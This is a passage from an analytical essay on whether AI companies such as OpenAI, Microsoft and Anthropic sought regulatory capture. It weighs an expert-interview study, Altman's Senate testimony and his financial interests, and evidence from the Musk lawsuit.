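| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Control of information, such as withholding details of training data | 9 |

Most of the experts feared that industry influence would produce weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted it was happening. One said AI developers were not yet trying to use regulation to keep out competitors because they had not yet managed to commercialise their products. Another thought regulatory barriers to entry made little difference when a training run cost a billion dollars.

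Wei and colleagues usefully correct Stigler's theory, which is still what most people in AI mean by regulatory capture. They explain that modern researchers also use the term when companies weaken regulation. Capture requires two things: an outcome that is bad for the public, and industry influence that caused it. By this definition, Altman's 2023 request for a licence requirement could not have been capture, because Congress never created one. The defeat of SB 1047 could have been, but only if the bill was in the public interest and OpenAI's lobbying helped to defeat it.

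The experts disagreed about why companies ask for regulation. One thought some companies genuinely prioritized public safety. Another said that sincere supporters could find their position "accidentally or purposely co-opted" by people with more selfish aims, which is close to Yandle's account. The former congressional staffer suggested that large companies want to turn their existing practices into law, so that they pay nothing extra while their competitors have to catch up. Wei and colleagues also write that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. Perrigo's report on OpenAI's European lobbying is one of the two articles they cite for this, so their claim is not independent confirmation of the European case.

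The study is limited as evidence about OpenAI. Wei and colleagues did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models, so the experts were describing these companies' motives from outside. The counts show how many interviews a method came up in, not how often companies used it or whether it worked. The experts spoke before the main fight over SB 1047, and most of them did not think industry had already captured American AI policy.

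Research from 2026 also suggests that industry arguments mostly push towards weaker rules. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), a study of how AI companies influence regulation, identified 249 instances of capture mechanisms, according to the abstract carried by the Social Science Research Council. The abstract lists the most common justifications as claims that regulation stifles innovation, that it creates red tape, and that the national interest is at stake. Kwon's letter and Lehane's 2025 submissions contain versions of all three. Altman's 2023 testimony was unusual because he asked for a rule that could have delayed his own products.

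Accusations of capture can also be self-serving. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some of them and cite statements by LeCun, who worked for Meta, and the investor Marc Andreessen. Meta would have suffered most from a strict licence, and Andreessen later helped to fund Leading the Future. Having an interest in the outcome does not make LeCun, Andreessen or Altman wrong.

### Altman's "no equity" answer

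In 2023, Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to run the new agency, then whether he made a lot of money. Altman said he was paid enough for health insurance and added, "I have no equity in OpenAI", as quoted in AIChief's *Sam Altman a question of trust*. The answer made his request for regulation look disinterested, because a man with no shares in OpenAI would seem to gain nothing from a rule that kept out its competitors.

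In May 2026 Altman testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against him and OpenAI. He confirmed that he holds an indirect interest in the company through the start-up funder Y Combinator, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Tech Brew's *Altman’s day in court* reported that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, suggested Altman had misled the Senate by leaving this out. Altman's lawyers responded to the cross-examination with a brief accusing Molo of "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations".

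Altman's answer to Kennedy was incomplete. It was true of direct shares, and he was replying to a half-joking question about his pay, so it is weak evidence of a plan to deceive. But he was asking Congress to regulate his own industry, and senators would have wanted to know about any financial interest he had in OpenAI, even a small one.

His other investments are much larger. The Indian Express' *Sam Altman held over $2 billion in stakes in OpenAI partner firms* described a court document listing nine companies he had invested in that had also done business with OpenAI. At the end of 2025, his stake in the fusion power company Helion was worth $1.7 billion and his stake in the payments company Stripe $633 million. Altman testified that he had asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion in late 2022, several months before he spoke to the Senate. He said he recused himself "on both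 sides" from the agreement the two companies signed in 2024.

These investments give Altman a reason to want OpenAI to grow, but little reason to want a licence. If officials delayed OpenAI's next model, the company might need less electricity, and Helion might lose a customer. The investments therefore explain Altman's later opposition to strict rules better than they explain his original request.

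Brockman has even more at stake. He disclosed a holding in OpenAI worth almost US$30 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI co-founder discloses $38 billion stake, financial ties to Altman* (the headline uses Singapore dollars). A regulation that reduced the company's value by 1 percent would cost him almost US$300 million, about 12 times what he and his wife gave to Leading the Future. He may well believe that state AI laws are bad for the country, but the donation would also make sense as an investment.

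### Testimony from inside OpenAI

The trial produced evidence about how Altman treated OpenAI's safety rules. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said in a deposition that he had told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the company's internal safety board. That was incorrect. When lawyers asked whether she believed he was telling the truth at the time, she said no (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*).

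Altman had told Kennedy in June 2023 that the safety board was part of how OpenAI decides whether a model is safe to release. If Murati is right, he was prepared to get around the process he had offered the Senate as reassurance. Her account is a good argument for outside regulation, since it shows how easily a chief executive can get past an internal check.

It is weaker evidence about whether he wanted that regulation. A person can favour a speed limit and still drive too fast, especially if everyone else is speeding. A sincere developer might ask the government for rules because of this kind of competitive pressure. But Altman's general honesty affects how much anyone should rely on his account of his motives. Molo told the court that Murati, OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever and two former directors had testified that Altman lied to or misled them. Altman said he did not know what they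 had said but did not agree, The Mendocino Voice reported.

The jury rejected Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman (Tabios, 2026). Musk had claimed breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, so the jurors did not have to decide whether Altman had been candid with senators in 2023.

Lapowsky gives a better account of how OpenAI's policy changed. The board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and soon had to take him back. Chris Lehane advised him during the crisis as a consultant, joined OpenAI early in 2024, and by August had replaced Makanju as head of global policy. A former employee said the company had moved Makanju to a less prominent job against her will. OpenAI declined to comment on personnel.

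Lehane's friends and opponents both describe him as a fighter. One friend and former colleague imagined him answering critics with, "No, we don't want it to be regulated." Those are the friend's words, so they don't show what Lehane thought. His record before OpenAI is firmer evidence, since he had helped Airbnb resist local housing rules and the cryptocurrency industry defeat its critics in Congress. OpenAI probably expected some political fights when it hired him as head of policy.

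But Lehane cannot be the whole explanation. His effect on OpenAI's policy goals is less clear than his effect on how hard it fought. OpenAI told Lapowsky that it had opposed SB 1047 before Lehane took over policy, and it had sent its white paper to European officials well before he joined.

Many OpenAI staff disagreed with the company's opposition to SB 1047. The former employee said that longtime staff considered the bill fairly light and were surprised when the company opposed it. Kwon told employees in a note that they were welcome to sign the open letter supporting the bill. The former employee also said that some safety-minded staff later left, partly because of Lehane's growing influence. OpenAI says it still relies on technical staff when forming its policies. If the former employee is right, OpenAI's position could have shifted without anyone changing their mind, because the people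 who most wanted regulation were leaving.

### Microsoft and Anthropic under the same pressures

Microsoft changed its position much as OpenAI did. In 2023 it wanted licences for models and data centres and, unlike OpenAI, publicly endorsed the Blumenthal-Hawley framework. In 2025 Brad Smith warned the Senate against "pre-approval requirements". He was Microsoft's president both times, so a new policy chief cannot explain Microsoft's change. This suggests that politics and competition with China also mattered more at OpenAI than Lehane's arrival did.

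Microsoft's retreat also weakens the theory that it wanted to raise rivals' costs. Microsoft already owned many data centres, so licensing them would still have given it a considerable advantage in 2025. If it wanted licences mainly to keep out competitors, it had little reason to stop asking for them. Its support fell when licensing became unpopular in Washington, as one would expect if the company was seeking goodwill or if the new administration's arguments had persuaded its executives.

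Anthropic faced the same president and the same Chinese competitors as OpenAI, but its requests became stricter as its models became more capable. It wanted tests before release in 2023, gave SB 1047 lukewarm support in 2024, and endorsed SB 53 in 2025 before Newsom signed it. In June 2026 it proposed that the government be able to block or reverse a deployment. This is what we would expect if its executives were sincerely worried. OpenAI's requests became weaker between 2023 and 2025, although Altman was predicting AGI within four years. Politics may have made that retreat attractive, but Anthropic's example shows that OpenAI could have held its position.

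Anthropic's record also has a commercial explanation. The former congressional staffer's remark about turning existing practices into law fits Anthropic's transparency proposals better than anything OpenAI asked for, because Anthropic already published most of what those rules would require. Anthropic has supported more concrete rules than OpenAI, but it has been just as careful about who could stop it from releasing a product. It asked Wiener to limit the state's power under SB 1047 to act before any harm had occurred, and its own draft bill would make the government go to a federal judge to halt a model.
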